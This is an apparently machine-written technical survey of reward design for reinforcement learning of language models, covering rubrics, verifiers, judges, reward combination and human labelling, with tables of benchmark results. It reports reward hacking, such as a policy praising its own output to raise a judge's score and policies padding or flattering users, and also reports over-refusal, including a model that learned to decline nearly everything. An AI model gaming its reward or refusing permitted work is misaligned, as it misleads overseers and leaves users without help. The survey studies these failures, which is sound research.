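Weng and colleagues compared several rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with each one, changing only the reward. For each of 13,000 prompts, GPT-5 wrote a rubric, and another model wrote short programs to check explicit constraints such as lengths and forbidden words. The "overall score" in the table is a judge's rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10, and WritingBench is a set of 1,000 writing tasks graded by a model.

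| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The preference reward model was almost as good as the full combination for writing but didn't improve the IFEval score. On IFBench, a harder test of exact instructions, it raised the score from 13.4 to 17.9, while the full combination reached 21.3. Yin and colleagues also used this reward model for their main runs. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, its accuracy is 77.6% in mathematics but only 66.2% on precise instructions, its weakest category.

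Developers should first write programs to check every constraint they can, then use a judge for the rest. "Keep it short" doesn't set a limit, so a program that assumes one may reject a good answer. Model-written programs need auditing for the same reason. Even the full combination scores low on IFBench, so there is still a lot of room for improvement.

### Factual questions

Short factual questions can be graded against reference answers, but the verifier has to recognise a correct answer in different words. In the TruthRL experiments, a model learned to decline nearly everything when a strict program graded its answers. A sensible first choice is a verifier that accepts paraphrases, combined with a reward that scores "I don't know" above a wrong guess.

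Human preferences are a poor substitute for checking facts, since annotators may reward a fluent mistake. Training against a preference reward model also doesn't seem to add much knowledge. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on famous and obscure subjects. In the GRPO runs that started from fine-tuned models, accuracy changed by between −1.9 and +3.3 points, while chat scores rose by far more. Accuracy rose by up to 10.5 points in runs that started directly from a pretrained model, but some of that gain may come from learning to answer questions at all.

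Rubrics don't automatically fix this either. On RewardBench 2's factuality questions, Weng and colleagues found that a judge was 69.4% accurate when using only a rubric and 76.8% accurate when giving an overall score. A model wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone, so it had to supply the facts itself. A rubric should state the correct fact and, ideally, its source.

Long answers are harder to check. A biography may contain 40 claims, and nobody has a reference for all of them. A judge that looks up the important claims is worth trying, but it can miss an omission that makes an accurate answer misleading. The evidence is good for short questions with references and much weaker for long answers.

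### Refusals under a written policy

Graded rules are the natural first choice when an organisation has already decided what its model may answer. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards produced far fewer needless refusals than human safety labels, but also a few more unsafe answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the underlying problem as "safety ambiguity", a conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. It recommends policy-specific guidelines and labels for individual rules, which would also improve human annotation.

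A judge can assess whether an answer refuses, scolds the user or gives operational detail, but not whether a user who claims to be a locksmith is one. The policy has to specify how the model should treat such claims, and the training prompts have to include them.

Rubrics written without the organisation's policy can make judgments less accurate. In the RewardBench 2 tests by Weng and colleagues, a judge using only a rubric chose correctly on 84.1% of safety questions, compared with 90.5% for an overall judgment. A model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone has no information about what the organisation allows.

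The evidence for graded rules is fairly strong but comes mostly from one company, which wrote the policies, trained the models and labelled many of the answers. Over-refusal is still the main risk, so the test set should include many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Medical, legal and financial advice

Software can check parts of professional advice, for example by recomputing a dose or a loan repayment, or by confirming that a cited statute exists. But most of the value of advice comes from identifying what matters for the particular user, who has often left out the fact needed to do that. A rubric should therefore reward asking whether the user is pregnant, or which country they live in, when the answer depends on it.

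A good place to start is to have qualified experts write reference answers and a model turn each one into a rubric. On HealthBench, these rubrics worked about as well as ones written by physicians. The main danger is that training produces answers that cover more but are less correct, as happened with some medical models trained on rubrics.

In law, judges were better at deciding whether listed sentencing factors fitted a case than at assessing a whole legal analysis. Breaking legal and financial advice into similarly narrow questions seems wise, although the medical results may not carry over unchanged.

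### Creative writing

General reward models are bad at predicting which piece of writing people prefer. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, tested two leading ones on pairs of mostly Chinese creative texts, and each picked the text people preferred about 56% of the time. Unfamiliarity with Chinese can't be the main reason, because both scored about 91% on a Chinese version of a general benchmark. A reward model the researchers trained on 200,000 of their own preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing, still reached only 64.7%.

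They then built a generative reward model that compares two texts. It writes principles suited to the request, criticises both texts and scores each one. During training, the policy writes a group of texts for each request, and the method picks one at random as the reference. Each text that scores higher than the reference gets a reward of +1, and the others get −1. If nearly all the texts get the same reward, the method discards the request, because the reference was probably an outlier.

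The generative reward model matched people's preferences on only 57.5% of the creative pairs, fewer than the researchers' own scalar reward model did, which gives each text a single score. Yet the policy trained with the generative model wrote better. Starting from a pretrained model, it scored 3.84 on a test of 211 writing requests, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the scalar model. A separate reward model, fitted to human preferences on those same requests, gave the scores.

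The scalar-trained policy started producing gibberish during training. Explanations of how well it had met the request made up 22% of its output length, compared with about 4% for the other policy. Yet the scalar-trained policy scored highest on WritingBench, so human readers should also check outputs that score well on that benchmark.

Human readers saw a smaller difference when both policies started from a model that had already been fine-tuned. In 166 comparisons, they preferred the policy trained on pairs 28 times and the scalar-trained one 18 times, and called the rest equal. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance. Jia and colleagues changed both the training algorithm and the reward, so the advantage may not come from comparing pairs alone. Comparing pairs seems most useful for preventing a collapse, and is perhaps only slightly better when the scalar reward works well.

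Feedback can also come from a rubric written for the request. In *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for a request, merges them into 5 to 8, and then describes what each level of quality looks like. For an argument, the levels might separate irrelevant evidence from relevant evidence, and relevant evidence from evidence that the writer explicitly connects to the conclusion. The model being trained receives the rubric before writing, and a judge uses the same rubric to score the result.

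With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this gave a WritingBench score of 0.863, compared with 0.766 for rubrics a model wrote in one step and 0.681 for the original model. Four experts also rated the outputs, and their average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708. That is reassuring given the benchmark's weakness, although the experts applied WritingBench's criteria instead of saying what they liked. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare their rubrics with a preference reward model, and some of the gain may come from having the rubric in the prompt.

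For creative writing, a reasonable first attempt is to collect preferences from people who read that kind of writing, train a judge on them to compare pairs of responses, and use rubrics to check that a response does what the request asked. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, but the sonnet's quality is a matter of taste. Optimising for one average taste will probably make the writing more uniform.

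### Emotional support

Someone who has just lost a job may want comfort first and help with applications later, but a fixed rubric would reward the same things throughout the conversation. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a new rubric at each turn. Each rubric divides its weight among understanding the person's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward.

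Suppose a mostly comforting reply scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 on these three dimensions, and a reply that offers a plan scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 early in the conversation, the comforting reply has the higher weighted total, 0.64 to 0.51. If the person then asks what to do and the weights become 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the reply with the plan has the higher total, about 0.68 to 0.45.

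The researchers trained the rubric writer on 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. They then used its rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and tested the policy on SentientBench, where a language model plays a distressed user.

| Reward | Score | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.1 | 3% |
| Scalar reward model | 22.9 | 1% |
| Changing weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 | 1% |
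| Equal weights, changing criteria | 64.2 | 34% |
| Changing weights and criteria | 91.4 | 72% |

The scalar reward model came from an earlier method for emotional support, so the table doesn't show how a reward model trained on fresh human preferences would have done. The success rate also varied by judge, from 30% with GPT-5.5 to 72% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the method beat its predecessors with all three.

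Human annotators also preferred the new policy. In a blind comparison of replies from three policies, fifteen annotators with backgrounds related to psychology chose the new policy's reply as the best 51.5% of the time and each of the two older ones' about 24%. But on 166 other pairs of replies, the rubrics gave a higher score to the reply that people preferred only 59.4% of the time and to the other reply 29.1%, with ties on the rest. The rubrics capture part of what people value in a supportive reply, and a policy could learn to exploit their errors.

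None of this measures whether users felt better a week later. A reply can comfort someone by agreeing with a harmful belief, and users' immediate ratings would reward it, as they may have done in the GPT-4o update. Huang and colleagues warn that their reward could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and call for monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance. Developers should not let empathy scores determine how a model responds to a crisis. A fixed rule can require the model to direct someone at risk to help available in their country.

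### Contested moral and political questions

Questions such as whether a country should ban abortion or abolish inheritance tax have no correct answer that a model judge or a majority of annotators could supply. Training can also exaggerate a modest majority, as it can with sycophancy. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer that defends one side, a model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ that started out giving each side's answer equally often would end up giving the majority's answer about 98% of the time.

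*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developers' own judgment, provide evidence, or exercise legitimate authority. If annotators only extend the developers' judgment, someone who departs from the instructions has made a mistake. If they provide evidence about how readers react, their disagreement is part of the evidence. If they have authority over what the model should say, developers have to justify who got a vote and how they counted the votes.

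The annotators' demographic make-up, the treatment of disagreement and even the rating scale changed the trained model's behaviour in work by Ali and colleagues (2026), cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). *Hidden Consensus* also cites earlier findings that majority votes can under-represent some social groups. Some labels may not express a settled view, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, people can give an answer even when they had no preference before the question. This seems especially likely with an unfamiliar political dispute.

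On disputed questions, developers can reward an answer for representing the dispute well rather than for choosing a side. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for answers that present a set of defensible perspectives, with their trade-offs, uncertainties and the circumstances in which each applies. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable at a given time.

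This approach requires someone to decide which views are defensible, which is also a hard question. The range of acceptable views also changes over time, and in the past it included some terrible ones. Balance can also mislead on questions of fact. An answer about inheritance tax should present both sides of the argument about fairness, but it shouldn't present two versions of the current tax rate.

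For contested questions, a sensible first attempt combines a public written policy, graded rules for fair presentation, and fact-checks for the factual parts. People who hold each position can then say whether they recognise the answer's description of it. The evidence that the choice of annotators and voting rules matters is stronger than the evidence that any particular remedy works.

### A decision table

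| Type of request | What can be checked | Feedback to try first | Likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Final answers, test results | Automatic check | Incomplete tests, rejected correct answers | Strong |
| Exact instructions | Lengths, formats, required or forbidden words | Automatic checks, with a judge for quality | Misread constraints, poor answers that pass | Strong for checkable constraints |
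| Factual questions | Agreement with a reference or source | Verifier that accepts paraphrase, with credit for admitting ignorance | Fluent mistakes, needless "I don't know" | Good for short answers, weak for long ones |
| Refusals under a policy | Parts of the behaviour that the policy specifies | Graded rules | Over-refusal, wrongly classified requests | Fairly strong, mostly from one company |
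| Medical, legal and financial advice | Calculations, citations, stated facts | Rubrics based on experts' reference answers | Long answers that are less correct | Mixed in medicine, thin elsewhere |
| Creative writing | Length and form | Human preferences and a judge that compares pairs | Padding, self-praise, uniform style | Moderate, with small human tests |
| Emotional support | Required steps in a crisis | Human preferences, with rubrics that follow the conversation | Flattery, dependence | Promising, mostly from simulated users |
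| Contested questions | Factual claims | Written policy and graded rules for fair presentation | One group's view presented as neutral | Thin |

One message can belong to several rows. Suppose a pharmacy chain is training a health assistant, and a parent writes: "My daughter is four, weighs 16 kg and has a fever. I'm panicking. How much paracetamol can I give her? Under 60 words, please."

The dose is the most urgent part of the answer and the easiest to check. If the pharmacy's approved reference allows 15 mg per kilogram, a single dose for a 16 kg child is at most 240 mg. A program can find the dose in the answer, compare it with the limit and reject 2,400 mg, however kind the wording is. It also has to recognise doses given in millilitres of syrup, or it will penalise correct answers.

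The rest of the medical content needs a rubric. A pharmacist writes a reference answer, and a model turns it into criteria such as giving the minimum time between doses, warning against other medicines that contain paracetamol and naming the signs that someone needs urgent help. The pharmacist then removes criteria that only encourage longer answers, so that the policy doesn't learn to recite the whole leaflet.

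A program can check the 60-word limit, but the essential warnings may not fit within it. The company has to decide which requirement takes priority and write that into the policy, because neither a word count nor the rubric can determine this. One graded rule might require the answer to acknowledge the parent's panic without promising that the child is fine. To learn which tone parents find calming, the company can ask them to compare several safe answers.

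Other customers will bring requests from the remaining rows. One may ask for a lethal dose, which calls for the refusal policy and a rule about crisis support. Another may ask whether vaccination should be compulsory. The company could have the assistant explain the medical evidence and the main arguments without taking a side, then test that choice on people who disagree about the issue.

Before launch, pharmacists and doctors should compare the trained assistant's answers with the original model's, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. They should include questions where the customer has left out something important, such as liver disease. If they prefer the original model's answers, the company shouldn't release the new one, even if every reward went up.

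## Combining several rewards in one model

The pharmacy's health assistant needs a dose check, a rubric, a word limit and some measure of tone, sometimes all for the same answer, but reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. Developers can avoid combining rewards by using one kind per prompt, or by training on different rewards in successive stages or in separate models. Otherwise they have to add the rewards together or let one cancel another.

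### One reward for each type of prompt

DeepSeek trained its December 2024 chat model, DeepSeek-V3, with rule-based rewards where rules could check the answer and model-based rewards elsewhere. For open-ended questions, it also had the model vote on its own answers, following the approach of Constitutional AI. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy as a judge on the original RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%.

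*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces reward models that give only a score with a generative reward model that assesses answers using rubrics. DeepSeek trains the policy itself to be this reward model, so the same network both answers and judges, and reports that a small but varied set of human annotations is enough. Training the two abilities together could keep the judge from becoming outdated as the policy improves, but a model that overlooks a kind of mistake when it writes may also overlook it when it judges.

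The Chinese company StepFun divides the work similarly in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Programs check logic, code and instruction following, and a model verifies answers in science and mathematics. For requests without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates the probability that the new one is better. That probability, after a penalty for length, is the reward. StepFun trains this reward model on preference pairs, so the system still depends on preferences even though it uses no scalar reward model.

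If each prompt has only one reward, developers don't have to weigh different rewards against each other on the same answer. Under GRPO, they don't have to match the rewards' scales either, because GRPO divides the scores in each group of answers by their standard deviation. Scores of 0 or 1 and scores that range over 20 points both end up with a standard deviation of 1. But some developers, including Weng and colleagues, skip this division. A check that half of the answers pass then produces adjustments of ±0.5, while a reward model might produce adjustments of ±9, so the prompts scored by the reward model dominate the update.

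The mix of prompts also implicitly weights the rewards, since a policy trained on nine mathematics problems for every chat request learns mostly from the verifier. In the mixed runs of Yin and colleagues, using the verifier for the mathematics half improved mathematics but made chat somewhat worse. A request like the worried parent's needs several rewards at once.

### Adding rewards on the same answer

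The simplest way to use several rewards on one answer is a weighted sum, as in OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards. According to the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Kimi k1.5 also adds a length reward to its other rewards with an explicit weight. The result depends heavily on the scale of each reward.

Suppose a reward model's scores run from −10 to 10, and a program adds 1 if the paracetamol dose is within the approved limit. The policy writes four answers to the parent. Answer A is warm and fluent but gives ten times the safe dose. B gives a safe dose clearly, C gives a safe dose curtly, and D rambles and gives an unsafe dose. The last five rows of the table show the adjusted rewards from different methods.

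| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 9 | 3 | −4 | −8 |
| Dose check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model alone | 1.38 | 0.46 | −0.61 | −1.23 |
| Plain sum | 1.31 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −1.31 |
| Sum with the check multiplied by 20 | −0.09 | 1.13 | 0.52 | −1.56 |
| Each reward standardised, then added | 0.38 | 1.46 | 0.39 | −2.23 |
| Dose check as a gate | −0.89 | 1.54 | 0.23 | −0.89 |

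In the plain sum, the check moves each adjusted reward by less than 0.1, and the policy still learns most strongly from the answer with the dangerous dose. GRPO's standardisation removes differences of scale between prompts, but it doesn't help here because it is applied to the totals, where the reward model's score already far outweighs the check.

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, makes the same point in general terms. If developers standardise rewards only after summing them, the component that varies most can dominate, even if the others have substantial weights. A reward's influence depends on how much it varies among the answers to one prompt, rather than on its nominal range. If the reward model had scored all four answers between 3.0 and 3.3, the plain check would have decided the ranking. With a fixed weight, a reward can therefore have almost no effect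 on the ranking for one prompt and decide it for another.

### Matching the scales

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team on models that simulate the software environments in which agents work, combines a judge's score with the result of a check run by a program. The judge rates each output from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the team multiplies the average rating by five to get a score from 5 to 25. The team also rescales the program's result from 0 or 1 to 0 or 25, then combines the two scores in a ratio of 9 to 1, judge to program. If these are the weights in a sum, passing the check is worth as much as an extra 0.56 points on the judge's average rating. Without the rescaling, it would be worth about 0.02 points.

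The Qwen team credits the check with limiting reward hacking. The policy had learned to praise its own output with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score but couldn't affect the check. As further remedies, the team changed the judge's instructions and hid the policy's reasoning from the judge.

*AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) adds a reward based on model-extracted rules to a reward model's score. Wang and Xiong gave 256 preference pairs to DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to explain why one answer in each pair was better. The model then extracted rules from its reasoning and merged duplicates. During training, a small judge model decides which rules each answer satisfies. The share it satisfies, $s$, lies between 0 and 1, so Wang and Xiong rescale it to $10s - 7.5$ before adding it to the reward model's score.

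Under GRPO, subtracting 7.5 changes nothing, because every answer to the prompt loses the same amount. Wang and Xiong sampled two answers per prompt, and with only two, GRPO normalizes the rewards to the same pair of values however large the gap between them is. The factor of 10 still matters, because it determines how often the rules can overturn the reward model's choice.

The resulting Llama-3-8B policy had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Without rules, the same training gave 15.1%, or 16.8% with settings tuned to limit length. The gain was much smaller on prompts from the dataset used for training, where the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model rose from 75.9% to 77.2%.

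Wang and Xiong also tested the method without the rescaling, the judge's instruction to credit only concise answers, or both. These versions scored 14.5% and 16.5% on AlpacaEval, no better than the best run without rules. Some of the gain may therefore come from the pressure to be concise rather than from the rules.

In longer runs, with two passes over the data, the ordinary GRPO policy began to decline after step 52 on prompts like those in training, while the policy trained with rules did not. The GRPO run with settings tuned to limit length also did not decline on these prompts, but it did worse on AlpacaEval. Each measurement used only 128 prompts, so small differences between the curves mean little.

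### Standardising each reward separately

Developers can also standardise each reward separately within the group before adding the rewards together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* why this preserves more information. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both tests, GRPO gives the other the same adjusted reward whether it passes one test or both. With separate standardisation, its adjusted reward is twice as large if it passes both. GDPO then standardises the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

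Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and code. In the tool-use runs, a correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and a format reward was 0 or 1. Across five runs, GDPO earned higher rewards of both kinds than GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gain in correctness but did not teach the model the format. In mathematics, where answers also had to be short, GDPO raised accuracy on AIME problems by up to 6.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

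Standardising each reward separately risks magnifying small, possibly random differences in every reward, whereas GRPO magnifies them only in the total. It also penalises rare failures very heavily. If only one answer in a group of 16 fails a check, its adjusted reward on that check is −3.87, which is reasonable for a dangerous dose but excessive for a missing comma.

In the paracetamol example, standardising each reward separately puts B clearly first, but A still ties with C because equal weights let fluent writing make up for an overdose.

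### Letting a failed check cancel the score

A gate removes this possibility by making the rest of the reward depend on passing the check. The last row of the table adds 10 to the reward model's scores so that none is negative, and then sets the scores of the two answers with unsafe doses, A and D, to 0. Without the shift, A and D would still get 0, but C, which gives a safe dose, would keep its −4 and score below them.

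*Step 3.5 Flash* gates its preference reward by giving zero to any answer with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language. The reward is otherwise a probability of winning, so zero is the lowest possible value.

Gates also help when one requirement is much easier than another. For example, a policy can learn to write short answers long before it learns to solve competition problems. Liu and colleagues found that a policy often concentrates on the easy reward even when the harder one has a larger weight. They therefore counted the easy reward only if the harder one reached a threshold, so a short answer earned its bonus only if it was correct. This worked better for the harder goal than increasing its weight did. It also made the effects of changing the weights more predictable.

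*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, applies gates to rubrics. Each criterion is either essential or additional. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets no reward, however well it does on the additional ones. Repetition loops and mixed languages also cancel the reward.

The method also chooses a way to grade each criterion. For example, if an answer must give a time, a language model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct time, so it can't copy it by mistake. A model judge grades the criteria that no program can test. This lets one training run handle everything from pure mathematics to requests with a single checkable detail.

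Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model for questions about images, on three datasets and compared the results with training on ordinary verifiers.

| Training data | Ordinary verifiers | Rubrics with gates |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, which the researchers also used to pick the best checkpoint of each run. This probably inflates the scores in both columns. The second method also added rubrics and spread out reward scores that were too close together, so the gates may account for only part of the gain.

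A gate makes errors in the check more harmful, because a good answer that the check wrongly rejects loses its entire reward. A gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If each answer has a 5% chance of passing, all eight answers in a group fail about 66% of the time and get the same reward. Gates therefore suit essential requirements that can be checked reliably and that the policy already meets fairly often.

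### Training in stages

Developers can also use the rewards one after another. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, training for the Qwen team's reasoning model QwQ (2025) started with verifiers for mathematics and code, and later stages added general reward models and rule-based verifiers. Each stage can have its own prompts, learning rate and stopping point.

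The main danger is that a later training stage undoes the gains from an earlier one. In one of Bhaskar and colleagues' models, chat training lowered instruction-following scores by 15 points. The order can matter too. In Yin and colleagues' runs, starting with the verifier worked slightly better. Developers can reduce the risk of losing earlier gains by keeping some prompts from earlier stages in the later ones and rerunning the earlier tests after each stage.

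Weng and colleagues make a gradual change of reward within a single run. They put the rubric score $s_r$, the share of programmed checks passed $s_c$ and the judge's overall score $s_g$ on a scale from 0 to 1, then combine them:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, each score makes up a third of the reward. The researchers lower $\alpha$ steadily during training, so the overall impression counts for less and the specific requirements for more. If a prompt has no programmed checks, they leave out $s_c$ and divide by $1+\alpha$. Training four models this way raised their average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are relative to the same models before this training, so they don't show whether lowering $\alpha$ helped.

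### Merging separate specialists

DeepSeek-V4's developers keep the rewards apart for longer. They fine-tune a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, and then train it using GRPO with rewards suited to that domain. More than ten specialists then teach one final model through on-policy distillation, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

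$\pi_\theta$ is the final model, $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The final model writes an answer, and at each token, training compares the model's next-token probabilities with the specialist's. If the model is working on a proof, it learns from the mathematics specialist. The model gets feedback on each token, whereas a reward gives only one number for the whole answer.

The specialists' rewards never have to share a scale, and separate teams can work on them. DeepSeek says the method largely avoids the performance loss that is common when developers average models' weights or mix the rewards in one run.

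StepFun also trains specialists, including one for human preferences, but its general model at first learns only by imitating their answers, whereas DeepSeek's gets corrections on answers it wrote itself. Before this imitation stage, a filter removes specialist answers with faults such as mixed languages or excessive reasoning. StepFun then trains the general model with reinforcement learning. It argues that training one model directly on everything often sacrifices expertise, while maintaining many separate models costs too much.

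Merging specialists takes a lot of engineering. DeepSeek had to build a system that stores the specialists' weights centrally, loads them when needed and sorts the training examples so that each specialist's final layer loads only once per small batch. The final model can also pick up a specialist's faults, such as padding learned from a flawed reward. And with distillation, developers must still choose which specialist to use as the source for the answer to the worried parent, who needs medical accuracy, brevity and reassurance together.

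### Asking a stronger judge about uncertain cases

A developer may also have two judges for the same quality, such as a reward model that takes little compute to run and a strong LLM that is more accurate but takes more. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use the LLM only when the reward model is uncertain. Averaging the two scores would require running the LLM on every answer.

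A small reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 6,800 preference pairs, compares two answers and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is relative to its training data. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 makes the comparison instead. The choice of judge isn't based on how close the two answers are in quality, because a stronger judge adds little when people would disagree about which is better.

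Xu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, which includes many pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. They compared it with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
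| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge unfamiliar pairs. When it judged 44.1% of the pairs, the test took 3,007 seconds with unfamiliar pairs and 2,615 with random ones, compared with 5,642 when it judged all of them. By rough interpolation, the advantage over random selection would be about 2 points instead of 4.8 for the same running time.

The effect on trained policies was small. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the reward model alone raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 24.5% to 28.1%. Sending unfamiliar pairs, 18.3% of the total, to DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 29.8%, while sending about as many random pairs gave 28.5%. On AlpacaEval, the scores were 25.4% with the reward model alone, 26.5% when sending unfamiliar pairs and 26.0% when sending random pairs. Differences this small could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues didn't train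 a policy with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it is also unclear how much improvement was possible.

Scale is a problem here too, because DeepSeek-R1 outputs only which answer is better or that they are tied, while the reward model outputs a difference in scores. Xu and colleagues convert a verdict into a large score difference by treating it as almost certain, so a single wrong verdict can strongly affect the update.

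Developers can also keep a pool of reward models and choose one for each prompt. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* describes a method that makes this choice by first estimating each reward model's strengths from preference data, then revising the estimates as the policy changes. The method beat the individual reward models and ensembles of them on tests of chat and reasoning, while running only one reward model per answer.

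### How much the mix contributes

Production reports show which combinations developers use, but rarely isolate the effect of the combination. DeepSeek-V4, for example, has a new architecture, a different optimiser and more pretraining data than its predecessors, so its benchmark scores can't show whether rubrics were better than a scalar reward model, or whether training ten specialists was better than one mixed run.

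StepFun tested some parts of its reward system. Using a model instead of a standard program to verify science and mathematics answers improved results by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. Penalising the generative reward model for reaching the right verdict by faulty reasoning added 0.5% to 3% on each benchmark over 200 steps. These experiments support using the individual judges but don't compare ways of combining them.

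The smaller studies give better evidence on combining rewards, but most used models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and benchmarks graded by other models. A developer can run the missing comparison on a small version of the intended model by removing one reward at a time while keeping the prompts and number of steps the same. It also helps to record how much each reward varies within the groups, because a reward that varies much less than the others has almost no influence, whatever its assigned weight.

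A reasonable starting point is to use one reward per type of prompt, with gates for the few requirements that an answer must never break. When several rewards apply to the same answer, developers should put them on a common scale before choosing the weights. Training separate specialist models is worthwhile mainly when a single run keeps improving one ability while making another worse.

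## Deciding which labels to buy from people

A developer with 100,000 preference pairs can have a model judge label all of them, but may only be able to pay people to label a few thousand. Adding AI labels to human ones didn't help in the summarisation experiment by Lee and colleagues, so it matters which pairs people label and how training uses those labels.

### Sending people the doubtful pairs

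People's time is wasted on pairs that the judge has already labelled correctly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the AI labels that are most likely to be wrong. Their method works in a cycle:

1. A language model labels every pair, using a description of the task and the user's criteria.
2. The developers train a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one, then rank the pairs by this gap.
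4. They keep the labels with large positive gaps and flip those with strongly negative ones.
5. People label pairs from the doubtful region, starting with those that just missed being flipped.
6. The developers train a new reward model on the confident labels and the human ones, then return to step 3.

A reward model can contradict labels it was trained on because it learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If one label conflicts with the pattern in thousands of others, the model will score the response the labeler preferred only slightly higher than the other, or lower.

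In step 6, the developers leave out part of the uncertain middle of the ranking and repeat each human label four times so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. To save human labels, Xu and colleagues run the cycle on a random quarter of the dataset. The final reward model then labels the whole dataset for DPO or supplies the reward for PPO.

Xu and colleagues claim that this matches full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human labels. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and the reward model reached 89.6% on test pairs after people had labelled 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people had labelled 7%. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on different sets of labels, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

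| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so RLTHF's lead over the cleaned human labels is modest.

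Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels for this experiment and used those in the two public datasets instead. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped the ones it contradicted, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. These cleaned labels served as the ground truth, and also as the answers when the method sent a doubtful pair to "people".

Xu and colleagues argue that the public labels contain many mistakes, which would be concentrated in the doubtful region and unfairly penalise their method. The higher win rates after cleaning support this. But the cleaning used every human label in the dataset, and it removed many of the labels that are hard for a reward model to learn, probably including some honest differences in taste. The experiment therefore shows that 6 to 7% of the labels can be enough to recover a cleaned version of human preferences.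 A company buying new, uncleaned labels might need more.

### Where the saving comes from

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 20% wrong, and the developers can afford 700 human labels. If people check random pairs, they will correct about 140 of the 2,000 errors. Even if every pair they check is an error, 1,300 errors remain, and any further improvement has to come from pairs that nobody has checked.

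Flipping labels that the reward model strongly contradicts can correct some of the errors. Suppose there are 500 such labels, of which 400 are wrong. Flipping all 500 corrects 400 errors and creates 100. If half of the 700 pairs that people label also had wrong labels, people correct another 350. That leaves 1,250 errors among the other 8,800 pairs.

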